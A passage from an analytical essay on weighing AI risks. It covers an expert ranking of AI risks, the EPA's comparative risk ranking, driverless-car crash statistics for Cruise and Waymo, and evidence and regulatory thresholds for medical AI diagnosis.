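| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | outside the top five |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order means little. Concern was also spread widely: 26.8% of the panel picked the leading risk, compared with the 12.5% that would have picked each risk if the experts had used all their picks and distributed them evenly.

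Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The study's "catastrophic" category includes losses that build up gradually, so it covers some everyday harm as well as dread risk. One panelist pointed out that a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries losing a year of work would meet the financial threshold, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The panel may also have been unusually worried, because its members rated risks in their own specialties. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

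The two rankings differ most visibly on overreliance and unsafe use, which covers emotional dependence on AI, misplaced trust and reliance on it in emergencies. This risk came eighth among top concerns and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Risks outside a person's specialty may stand out more to them, and experts may care about harms the severity scale does not capture.

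Only the 111 experts who listed overreliance as a field they knew could rate its severity, while all 272 could pick it as a concern. Everyone on such a panel is familiar with chatbots, which may have made the problem come to mind easily. On the other hand, the severity scale had ten columns, including deaths, financial loss and privacy, but none for the loss of judgment or independence. One expert described overreliance as something that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", which is hard to place on a scale that starts with minor injuries and small sums of money.

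Comparing the 111 with everyone else would help separate the two explanations. If both groups picked overreliance equally often, its salience to outsiders could not explain the gap, and the severity scale would be the likelier cause. Either way, the mismatch counts against the idea that attention always favours catastrophe, because experts moved a slow, undramatic harm up the list when they could choose freely.

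### Ranking risks to set priorities

The Delphi study is a recent case of comparative risk ranking, in which a panel ranks hazards by the harm they do and an institution checks that ranking against where its money and attention go. The classic example is *Unfinished Business*, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in 1987. About 75 of the agency's managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems separately for cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and damage to things such as buildings and crops, and did not merge the results into one list.

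The panel then compared its rankings with opinion polls and with where the EPA directed its effort. Hazardous waste sites worried the public and took up much of the agency's effort, but the panel judged their risks to be medium or low. Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, ranked at or near the top for cancer risk but received little effort. The difference resembles the one between dread risk and everyday harm. Waste dumps had caused a national scandal in 1978, when families had to leave their homes at Love Canal in New York State, whereas radon kills people one at a time, with no single event for reporters to cover.

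Overall, the EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the panel's estimates. Unlike a survey experiment, this comparison provides evidence of what a government did. It doesn't prove that public fear set the agenda, but the agency was carrying out laws written by Congress, which answers to voters.

Attention follows events, and ranking corrects for this by giving hazards with no headlines the same scrutiny as those with many. But a hazard's rank leaves out much of what a decision requires. The EPA panel deliberately ignored how easily a risk could be controlled, whether people had accepted it voluntarily, and whether its burden was fair. Voluntariness and fairness help shape the public's judgments of risk, so the panel and the public disagreed partly because the panel left them out. The panel also ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. A problem could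 therefore rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it, and cutting that spending might move it back up the list.

Tractability, meaning how far action can reduce a risk, can reverse the order of priorities. Suppose one risk kills 1,000 people a year and a restriction would cut that by 1%, while another kills 100 and an equally costly restriction would halve it. The first risk is larger, but restricting it would save 10 lives a year, while restricting the second would save 50. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for a second set of estimates that assumed pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation, though they did not ask which measures would work. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%, while that from concentration of power fell only from 18% to 11%. This comparison is rough, because each expert may have imagined different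 policies.

Ranking the estimates also hides their uncertainty. The 95% interval for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is 16.9% to 26.4%, which overlaps with the interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%. Experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes, where there are few past cases to learn from. Ranks also depend on how a panel divides up the list of risks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both state weapons programmes and lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools, and splitting it in two could change its rank even though the danger stayed the same.

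A ranking by total harm also leaves out who suffers it. The Delphi panel judged that AI users and the affected public were the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI held most of the responsibility. The people best placed to withhold a system therefore bear less of the harm if they wrongly release it. Even if a category of risk ranks high, withholding a particular system may not reduce that risk, since the effect depends on what people would use instead.

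## Driverless cars and everyday road deaths

When a regulator takes driverless cars off the road, many of their passengers will ride with human drivers instead, so the natural comparison is with deaths from ordinary driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American road death rate at about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year would result in about 43,000 deaths, or nearly 120 a day. The rate has stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, even though cars have become safer. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complained in July 2026 that people expect driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting" the human record, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*.

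### The end of Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026). She survived with serious injuries.

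California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had shown officials video of the collision and the first stop but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. It stopped driverless service everywhere that month. In 2024 it agreed to a consent order with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) over its failure to report the crash fully. GM stopped funding the taxi service that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

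Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, name this crash as one of two that were each enough to reduce public confidence and shut down a driverless program. In the other, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Both programs ended after a single vivid event, which looks like an effect of dread.

But Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, has continued to expand its service despite deaths. Its cars had been in two fatal crashes by the end of 2025. In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into the lane of an empty Waymo, much as in San Francisco. He struck the side of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph, and later died in hospital. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Waymo told the police and the public how fast its car was going and how far away the man was when the car detected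 him. Alvarez also reports that Brad Templeton, an industry veteran, thinks Cruise's handling of the aftermath in San Francisco and its dealings with regulators contributed to its shutdown.

If dread alone closed such services, a death should do more damage than an injury. Lost trust explains the difference better, but the Cruise car, unlike the Waymo in Dallas, also made a serious mistake of its own after the collision. Cruise's cars ran the same software, so another of them would probably have done the same thing, which gave the crash real signal value.

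No one can say whether the suspension led to additional deaths, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. A regulator cannot estimate the expected harm of a company's cars if it cannot rely on the company's reports, so suspending the permits until it could was defensible. The permanent closure was GM's choice, and GM gave commercial reasons for it.

### Waymo's record

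Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its mileage and crash data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. The 95% figure is based on few crashes, since Waymo's estimate of 55 fewer implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones.

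Teoh and colleagues, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provide the best outside check. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 through December 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that happened off public roads, under a human's control, or without a real crash, which left 736. Federal rules at the time required companies to report even the slightest contact, but people seldom call the police about a scratch, so the researchers read the accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. Including doubtful cases, they counted 159 such crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

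Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The results varied a good deal between cities.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
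| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin's figure comes from only two crashes, so it means very little. San Francisco's 35% probably understates the gap, because the human rate there covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city, where crashes are usually more frequent. Streetsblog USA (2026) adds that the figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

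Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where the human crash rate was highest, but this does not account for its lower overall crash rate. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still 67% below that.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo builds its own benchmark differently. It uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways, where it has driven few miles. It then weights each part of a city by its share of Waymo's driving. For crashes causing any injury, it also raises the human figure to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police, which implies a true number about 1.47 times the recorded one.

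Comparisons with human drivers also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo counts vehicles, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two cars whose miles are both in the total. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle rate with the human crash rate would overstate its cars' crash rate relative to human drivers' by a factor of about 1.7.

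Because of these choices, Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use. Waymo also counts more crashes involving its own cars, since it includes any alleged injury, however minor. Yet the two methods give almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. This agreement is good evidence that the reduction is real, though both methods depend on the same reports from Waymo to the federal government.

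Some critics object to using human drivers as the benchmark, which Streetsblog USA called a "way too low" bar. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". It is still the more useful figure for deciding whether to withhold driverless cars, because those drivers would still be on the road if the cars were withheld. It is less useful to a passenger who would otherwise hire a sober taxi driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. It does cite a study of insurance claims in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars (model years 2018 to 2021) and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall.

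Another problem is that the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, which left fewer people to injure. Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using federal reports from several companies. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having nobody in the car to injure is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo's best evidence against this objection is its airbag data, because its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. They did so 95% less often per mile than the human benchmark.

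Crash counts also leave out some harms. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison would not include this crash because nothing touched the Waymo, and the police data behind the human benchmark also omit untouched vehicles. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, June 2026) describes body camera video of a deputy constable having to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion.

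Such cases seem to be a small part of the total. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 72 of them, another road user hit the Waymo, 48 times from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious, for example by stopping in a bad place.

### Too few miles to compare deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring them takes far more driving. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate after n miles without a death is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet kills no more than 1.2 people per 100 million miles, which is within the recent American range, a company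 would need 3 ÷ (1.2/100 million) = 250 million miles without a death.

Waymo's cars have driven further than that, and they have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area reported that a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 was the first fatal one involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind in Tempe, Arizona, as the car was entering a parking lot. According to Understanding AI, the impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the injuries were fatal. This count may be incomplete because Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. It considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

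With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, because if 6.3 fatal crashes were expected, two or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, the upper limit is 2.3 per 100 million miles, almost twice the target of 1.2. Waymo would have needed about 525 million miles to meet the target with two fatal crashes.

That target is too strict, however, because it counts deaths per mile driven, whereas the Waymo count covers every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it. The figures from Teoh and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in the four cities they studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle involved separately. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes, and Waymo is known to have had two. A fleet as deadly as those human drivers would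 have two or fewer about 6% of the time. One more fatal Waymo crash over the same distance would raise that figure to 15%. The evidence on deaths is therefore encouraging but still weak.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes also cannot be assumed to apply to deaths. Waymo's city figures imply that one of its three serious crashes happened in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, and two around San Francisco. The two known deaths therefore probably occurred in two of those three crashes. For human drivers, a rough comparison of the two benchmarks suggests that only about one in ten crashes this serious is fatal. Waymo's cars may avoid most of the serious crashes they could cause or prevent, leaving mainly those that other people cause.

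Simulation can add some evidence before the miles accumulate. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving each vehicle in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, and it used only crashes that had already happened, so the test cannot reveal new kinds of failure.

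Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know". That is still a fair answer about deaths, but it is hard to defend for injuries, given how closely the later IIHS study and Waymo's own figures agree.

### Modestly better cars and faults they share

According to Waymo's summary, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared releasing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release prevented more harm.

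Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving, a share that now kills about 4,000 people a year. Cars that were 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, so a ten-year delay would cost 4,000 lives. If the released cars improved as fast as they would have in testing, waiting would never make up for that loss. But if they stayed only 10% safer, while a decade of further testing would produce cars that were 90% safer, waiting would save 3,200 more lives a year once the better cars arrived and make up the loss in 15 months. The case for early release therefore depends on whether cars keep improving after release. Continued improvement is the more realistic assumption because companies update their software constantly, though a bad early crash could also halt a program, as it did at Uber.

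The main objection is that cars in a fleet share software, so one fault can affect every car at once, whereas a drowsy driver endangers only the people near one car. In early April 2026, the robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down across Wuhan. They stopped where they were, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. China does not publish crash data, so the harm is unknown.

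In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo illegally passing a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin then listed 19 such cases there and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off, according to The Robot Report. Waymo recalled and updated its software, as McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) notes, but the problem continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further cases from January 2026. In one, a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the system, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed that bus in all, so human drivers did little better. But unlike one driver learning to stop for buses, a successful software fix improves the whole fleet.

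The break-even method used for hijackings also applies here. Cars that save 400 lives a year would lose their entire advantage if they carried a 1 in 10 chance each year of a shared fault that killed 4,000 people. For cars that save 3,600 lives a year, the break-even chance would be nine times as high. A modest safety advantage therefore leaves little room for error in estimating the risk of a rare disaster.

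The size of that tail depends on the size of the fleet. A tenth of American driving is 320 billion miles a year, which at an average of 30 mph means about 1.2 million cars in motion at any moment. If a fault caused one in every 300 of them to kill someone, about 4,000 people would die. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, which at 15 mph means roughly 1,600 cars in motion, so the same fault would kill about five people. These are rough averages, but they support expanding in stages, because a small fleet can collect evidence about everyday crashes while limiting the number of people a shared fault could kill.

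### Mandatory reports, miles and a matched benchmark

Reporting crash rates can correct for the dread that a single alarming crash causes. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and two federal agencies opened investigations. Up to the end of June, Waymo's cars had been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from its benchmark for human drivers. The investigations were still worthwhile because the car may have been going too fast for a street full of children, but the crash alone is no reason to think that human drivers would have been safer.

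The American reporting system provides only part of the data this correction needs. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, but not the miles they drive. Of the companies in the federal data, only Waymo publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. Tesla removes nearly all the important information from its reports, including the description of what happened. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

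Jang tried to avoid relying on mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about one-eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This approach covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash too often, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every kind would produce the same results.

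Jang also found problems in the data. Waymo files "none" as the type of driver in a driverless car, while Cruise filed "remote". An analyst who selected only "none" for 2021 through 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes, one from another company, and none from Cruise. The crash descriptions are also a weakness because the companies write them. When Jang had a language model read them to decide which vehicle had struck the other, it recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striker. Teoh and colleagues had people read the reports, but they too were relying on the companies' accounts.

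Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their miles every month, by place and by whether a human was supervising, and that NHTSA publish one standard record per crash. NHTSA has already raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. These changes would cost little, and requiring mileage reports would matter most. If companies had been required to report mileage in 2023, California could have compared Cruise's crash rate with that of human drivers, provided it trusted the reports. Penalties for incomplete reports are therefore necessary.

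Even perfect data on everyday crashes would reveal little about the risk of a fault that strikes the whole fleet. Each mile is a fresh test for everyday crashes, but a shared fault endangers all the cars together, so a thousand cars driving for a year provide something closer to one test than to a thousand. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. By the rule of three, six years without a mass-casualty failure put the 95% upper limit on their rate at 3/6 per year, or one every two years, no matter how many miles the cars drove. Each major software update may also introduce new faults.

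Regulators need other evidence of that danger, such as tests of each update before release and reports of stoppages and traffic violations that did not end in a crash. They also need limits on how fast a fleet grows. A television station and a school district brought the school bus fault to light. A company's cars can pass stopped school buses many times without adding to its crash rate.

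## Medical AI and missed diagnoses

A missed diagnosis may leave no trace, whereas a road crash leaves a wreck and often a police report, whoever caused it. Suppose an emergency doctor sends a woman home with a migraine diagnosis and she dies of a stroke a week later. If an AI system had advised the doctor, the woman's family could find its advice in the hospital's records and cite it in a lawsuit. If the hospital had decided against buying the system, probably nobody would ask whether it would have caught the stroke.

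In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical ones. He observed that people send money for a named girl who needs an operation, but few grieve over the extra deaths that follow when hospitals lose funding. In medicine, a lack of information matters at least as much as a lack of sympathy.

The public is also wary of AI diagnosis. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 Swiss adults about 17 tasks that AI might do. Medical diagnosis got the highest rating for risk if something went wrong, 72 out of 100, slightly above court judgments and driving. On average, participants put the right mix for diagnosis at 33 on a scale from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI), though only 13% wanted no AI at all. Participants rated the consequences of an error, so their answers give little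 indication of whether they think AI makes more errors than doctors do.

### How often doctors miss an illness

The best-known American estimate of misdiagnosis comes from a 2022 review for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. According to Antera News (2025), the review found that emergency departments misdiagnose 7.4 million people a year and that 1 patient in 350 dies or is permanently disabled as a result. The second figure applies to all emergency visits, about 130 million a year, so it implies roughly 370,000 deaths and permanent disabilities. David Newman-Toker, who led the review, later estimated with colleagues that misdiagnosis in all medical settings kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year.

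Emergency doctors' organizations objected that the 2022 review relied heavily on small studies from other countries. Its death rate, which accounts for about two-thirds of the 1-in-350 figure, came from a Canadian study in which one of 503 patients died after a delayed diagnosis. Applied to 130 million visits, that rate gives about 260,000 deaths a year. But because the rate is based on a single death, its 95% interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. Reviewers also struggle to tell whether a correct diagnosis would have saved someone who was already very ill. Misdiagnosis does serious harm, but nobody knows its base rate well enough to say how much an AI system could prevent.

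### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which it also announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the benchmark, which imitates how a doctor works through a case. The system first sees a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, has the full case and supplies each result on request, inventing a realistic one if the case does not include the test. A third program scores the final diagnosis against the true one on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct, and the benchmark adds up the cost of the tests.

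MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), one keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one watches costs, and one checks the reasoning for consistency. One patient had months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone pursued nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

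EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

These scores are impressive, but they don't measure lives saved. The journal chose its cases for their difficulty, whereas emergency doctors also have to recognize the many patients with nothing serious wrong. In the simulation, someone has already examined the patient and written down the findings. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could call in a hospital. A correct diagnosis helps only if a treatment exists, the doctor acts on the advice, and the patient would otherwise have received the treatment too late.

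### Evidence from real patients

Another *Science* study, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), tested AI in conditions closer to practice. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of real patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated, so the model had no influence on their care. Using only what the staff knew at triage, the model gave an exactly or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for the doctors.

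*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study in which nurses using an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system monitored inpatients and called the emergency response team automatically. Deaths fell, though other changes at the hospital could explain the association.

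The strongest randomized evidence on medical AI comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading of mammograms by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, 1.55 women per 1,000 had a cancer found between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI saved work without missing more cancers, though it did not measure whether fewer women died.

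Better diagnoses may also fail to improve patients' health. In a 2025 study at 15 clinics in Nairobi, covering nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, but their patients did not recover measurably better. Staff can also tire of a tool. Yesil's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026) reports a trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate system less and less as their shifts went on. Yesil's *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (2026) describes false alarms as the tradeoff for catching more critically ill patients.

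### The regulator's two errors

Approving a harmful or useless treatment is a Type I error, and rejecting or delaying a good one is a Type II error. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, have long complained that it fears Type I errors far more than Type II errors. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) attributes this to newspapers writing about the victims of a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". A Mercatus Center paper likewise attributes the agency's caution to fear of blame. Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) extends the complaint to AI, arguing that AI tools could do more to assist doctors "if we let them".

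The history of drug approval gives this argument only partial support. The FDA's great success was keeping thalidomide, a sedative, off the American market in the early 1960s. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, and the defects were so unusual that doctors eventually traced them to the drug. But the painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that no single doctor could have noticed the increase. Its victims were therefore as anonymous as the people in the invisible graveyard. An FDA scientist later estimated that the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

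Public attention therefore encourages caution about strange, traceable harm more than caution in general. An AI system that recommended a bizarre and fatal treatment would cause an outcry, while one that slightly increased the number of missed heart attacks could stay in use for years.

### Setting the threshold by severity

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, propose explicitly weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. A conventional drug trial gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, whatever the disease. They instead choose the approval threshold that minimizes expected harm, using a national study of the burden of disease to estimate how much patients lose from each error. Rejecting an effective drug does more harm when the disease is deadlier.

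An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gave a best threshold of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective therapy, and about 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The standard rule is therefore too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

A simplified calculation makes the logic clearer. Assume that half of the drugs entering a trial work, and let C₁ be the harm of approving a useless drug and C₂ the harm of rejecting a useful one. A trial's result is a score z, which averages 0 for a useless drug and θ for a useful one, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected harm is lowest if the regulator approves any drug that scores above

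z* = θ/2 + ln(C₁/C₂)/θ

A trial with a 2.5% threshold and a 90% chance of passing a useful drug has a θ of 3.24. Solving for C₁/C₂ gives the value judgment behind each threshold:

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Implied judgment |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | Wrong approval is about 8 times as bad as wrong rejection |
| 2.5% | Wrong approval is about 3 times as bad as wrong rejection |
| 27.9% | Wrong rejection is about 29 times as bad as wrong approval |

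Isakov and colleagues also let the size of the trial vary, so these ratios are only a rough guide to their model. Still, few people would call three to one the right ratio for a disease that kills most patients within a year.

The formula's weak point is the harm it assigns to a wrong approval. If that figure covers only ordinary side effects, it leaves out rare disasters such as another thalidomide. The formula can account for them by assigning more harm to a wrong approval, and a tenfold increase lowers the pancreatic threshold from 27.9% to about 10%. But someone still has to choose the size of the increase, and a drug trial provides little evidence for it.

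The FDA already relaxes its standards case by case for patients with few options, and UCLA Anderson Review credits this discretion with extending lives. A formal rule would make that discretion more predictable, but the agency has been slow to adopt one. *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a comment on the agency's January draft guidance, criticizes the first method in the draft for still holding the rate of wrong approvals fixed.

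The same reasoning supports accepting weaker evidence for AI where an illness is deadly and patients would otherwise see no specialist, and requiring stronger evidence where doctors already do well.

### Net benefit per 10,000 patients

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the base rate. On Microsoft's typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO made 62% fewer errors than the physicians (error rates of 20% and 53%). Suppose a similar system in a real hospital achieves well under half that reduction and prevents a quarter of the serious harm from misdiagnosis, but its false alarms and bad advice seriously harm 4 in every 10,000 patients.

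| Per 10,000 emergency patients | If misdiagnosis seriously harms 1 in 350 | If it seriously harms 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm without AI | 28.6 | 10.0 |
| Harm the AI prevents | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| New harm the AI causes | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Net benefit | +3.1 | −1.5 |

The system is identical in both columns, but the first favors deployment and the second favors withholding. The break-even point is a base rate of 1 in 625, well within the uncertainty that critics found in the federal estimate. A hospital would do better to measure its own rate of missed diagnoses than to use the national one.

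The first column also leaves out shared faults. Suppose a bad software update doubled the serious harm from misdiagnosis until someone noticed. The total harm would depend as much on how quickly the fault was detected as on how often such faults occurred. If one happened every year, it would cancel the system's benefit by lasting about five weeks. If one happened every decade, it would have to last almost a year.

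### What American rules require

The FDA regulates software that analyzes medical images, or that gives patients a diagnosis directly, as a medical device. Most such products reach the market when the maker shows that they are about as safe and effective as something already on sale. Makers usually show this with tests of accuracy rather than proof that patients live longer. Since 2022 the law has let makers obtain advance approval for planned updates.

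Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is exempt from FDA device regulation, provided it does not analyze images and the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA interpreted this exemption more broadly, allowing some tools to offer a single recommendation where only one is medically appropriate. The exemption relies on doctors to check the advice, which is a weak safeguard when they are tired.

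States decide who may prescribe drugs. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. The trial excludes controlled substances, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This staged approval sensibly begins with drugs that a doctor has already chosen. But by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate is probably below 1.2%.

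### Approval in stages

A fuller version of staged approval would start by running the AI on incoming patients without showing doctors its answers. Comparing those answers with the diagnoses that later proved correct would identify patients whose conditions the AI would have caught, much as the Boston researchers did with old records. This is the most direct remedy for the invisible graveyard because it identifies some of the victims who would otherwise go unnoticed, though it cannot show whether doctors would have acted on the AI's answers.

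The next stage would let a randomly chosen group of hospitals or shifts use the system. Random assignment would make this stage a trial, and trials of rare outcomes need very many patients. A trial would need about 430,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the net benefit of 3.1 per 10,000 in the first column. No company could recruit that many before release, but American emergency departments see as many in two and a half days. A regulator that required proof of fewer deaths before any release would therefore be requiring evidence that can be gathered only after release.

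But monitoring after release has a poor record in medicine. The FDA has approved many cancer drugs early on condition that later trials confirm their value, but a 2024 review by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that fewer than half of 46 such approvals had shown a clinical benefit after more than five years. Hospitals that have reorganized their work around an AI system would find it hard to give the system up. An approval that expires unless the company provides the evidence would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the data and the money.

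Reporting rules are also one-sided. Device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but nobody has to report a death that a withheld product might have prevented. A randomized trial corrects for this by comparing outcomes with and without the product.

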